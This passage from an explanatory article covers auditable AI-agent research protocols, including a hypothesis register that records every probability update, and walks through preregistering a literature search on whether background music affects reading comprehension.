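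The results came from a simulation of one of the theories, so the researchers knew the right answer. Without noise, the system always identified the correct theory. When more than 10% of the simulated responses were random, it could no longer identify one of the three, possibly because the program that wrote the candidate models was better at producing versions of the other two. Giving every theory an advocate doesn't help much if one theory is represented by weaker models.

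### Recording every change of belief

Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents often collect evidence and never use it, but they did not test systems that force an agent to update its beliefs. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) built one, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which they describe in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*. An agent enters each hypothesis in a permanent register with a probability that it is true. It can change that probability only by attaching evidence and a written reason. If the evidence is a computed result, the agent must also certify that the method was sound.

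The software allows the verdict "supported" only at a probability of 0.8 or more and "refuted" only at 0.2 or less. The agent can mark a hypothesis "dormant" if it can't test it further, but must explain why. Nobody can delete an entry, so a researcher can see how each verdict came about.

Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol on questions about which crystal structures a fixed simulation model favors. In one run, the agent gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50 and lowered that to 0.14 after testing. It then proposed a revised explanation at 0.58 and rejected that too, at 0.18. The register therefore recorded failed predictions.

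They also compared three runs of an agent using the protocol with three runs of an ordinary planning agent. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on explicit changes of belief, while the protocol agent regularly updated its probabilities after seeing evidence. But only the protocol agent had a tool for recording probabilities, so the comparison largely shows that it used the tool. The researchers did not measure whether its conclusions were more accurate.

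The agent also judged its own evidence. Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended as "supported". Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that these hypotheses may have been good or the agent may not have tested them severely. Hypotheses formed by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support. The researchers propose having an independent auditor review the evidence, but have not tested this.

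A run ended when the agent went three rounds in a row without using its tools, or after 24 hours. This prevents an endless search but lets the agent decide when it has seen enough. The probabilities are the agent's own estimates, so a threshold of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of the hypotheses that reach it are true. The protocol makes weak tests easier to spot, but only if someone reads the register.

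### A registration for the music prediction

The student from the earlier example could combine these ideas in one registration. In the last column of the table below, "tested" means an experiment in a similar setting supports that part of the registration, and "reasonable" means the part rests on argument or calculation.

| Part | What the student records | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Absence prediction | "No published experiment reports that background music changes reading comprehension." One experiment that compares music with silence and finds a difference on a comprehension test, with a two-sided p below 0.05, refutes it. | reasonable |
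| No-effect prediction | "Background music changes comprehension by less than 0.2 standard deviations." The 90% interval for the pooled effect supports this if it lies within ±0.2 and refutes it if it lies entirely above 0.2 or below −0.2. | standard statistics, but the limit is a judgement |
| Queries for the absence prediction | "Background music impairs reading comprehension", the same query with "improves", and versions with "songs", "lyrics" and "irrelevant sound". | effects of wording tested; this set only reasonable |
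| Queries for the no-effect prediction | Neutral queries that name music and reading but no result. | reasonable, and standard in systematic reviews |
| Access | A database that covers full texts, with a library login. | tested: logins came with much higher recall for two agents |
| Known papers | Twenty relevant experiments that the assistant doesn't see. The search must find at least 18. | reasonable |
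| Stopping rule | Run every listed query, screen up to 1,000 records and stop. For the absence prediction, stop early only if a person confirms a refuting paper. | reasonable |
| Scorer | A separate model with a fixed version and prompt. It sees the papers but not the prediction, the queries or the running total. | withholding a wrong suggestion tested for searching; only reasonable for scoring |
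| Verdicts | "Refuted", "supported" or "undecided". | option to call the data insufficient tested in another task |
| Reporting | Every trial run and changed prompt, and the final verdict whatever it is. | evidence from Registered Reports, which can't show cause |

The student should take the known papers from a source independent of the queries, such as the reference lists of reviews. If the student wrote the queries from those papers, they would be easy to find, so finding them would reveal little about the search's recall. The list should also include small or obscure experiments, because whether an absence prediction holds may depend on one of these.

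Twenty papers give only a rough estimate of recall. If the search finds 18, its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall could plausibly be as low as 72% (the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval). Even finding all 20 would show that recall is probably above 86%. To show with the same confidence that recall is at least 95%, the search would have to find 59 out of 59, and the known papers would have to be as hard to find as the unknown ones. For most predictions the student won't have that many known papers, so they should report the estimated recall with any absence prediction that survives.

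The absence prediction about music is already known to be false, so the student can use it to test the sweep. If the sweep fails to refute it, the student should fix the sweep before relying on its results about the size of the effect. The test is easy to pass, because several published experiments contradict the prediction and the sweep needs to find only one.

The student can hide their prediction from the scorer, although the scorer still has to read each paper's results. The student asks it for the average scores with and without music, their standard deviations and the number of readers in each group, rather than whether the paper "supports" something. The scorer should take these figures from the results section, because abstracts may contain spin. An ordinary program then pools the effects and applies the registered limits, so no model interprets the pooled effect. The student can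 check the scorer by mixing in papers with known results and papers that mention music only in passing.

Suppose the search finds 19 of the 20 known papers and the scorer extracts usable results from 31 experiments. The pooled effect is −0.16, with a 90% interval from −0.25 to −0.07. Most of the experiments are small and found no statistically significant effect, so the original rule of counting papers would have returned "confirmed". Under the registration, the verdict on the no-effect prediction is "undecided". Music probably reduces comprehension, but the loss could be smaller or larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

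The student might now be tempted to raise the limit to 0.3, which would change the verdict to "supported". The registration doesn't prevent this, but anyone who compares it with the final report can see that the limit changed. The student could instead register a new sweep that adds unpublished theses, or run an experiment large enough to narrow the interval.
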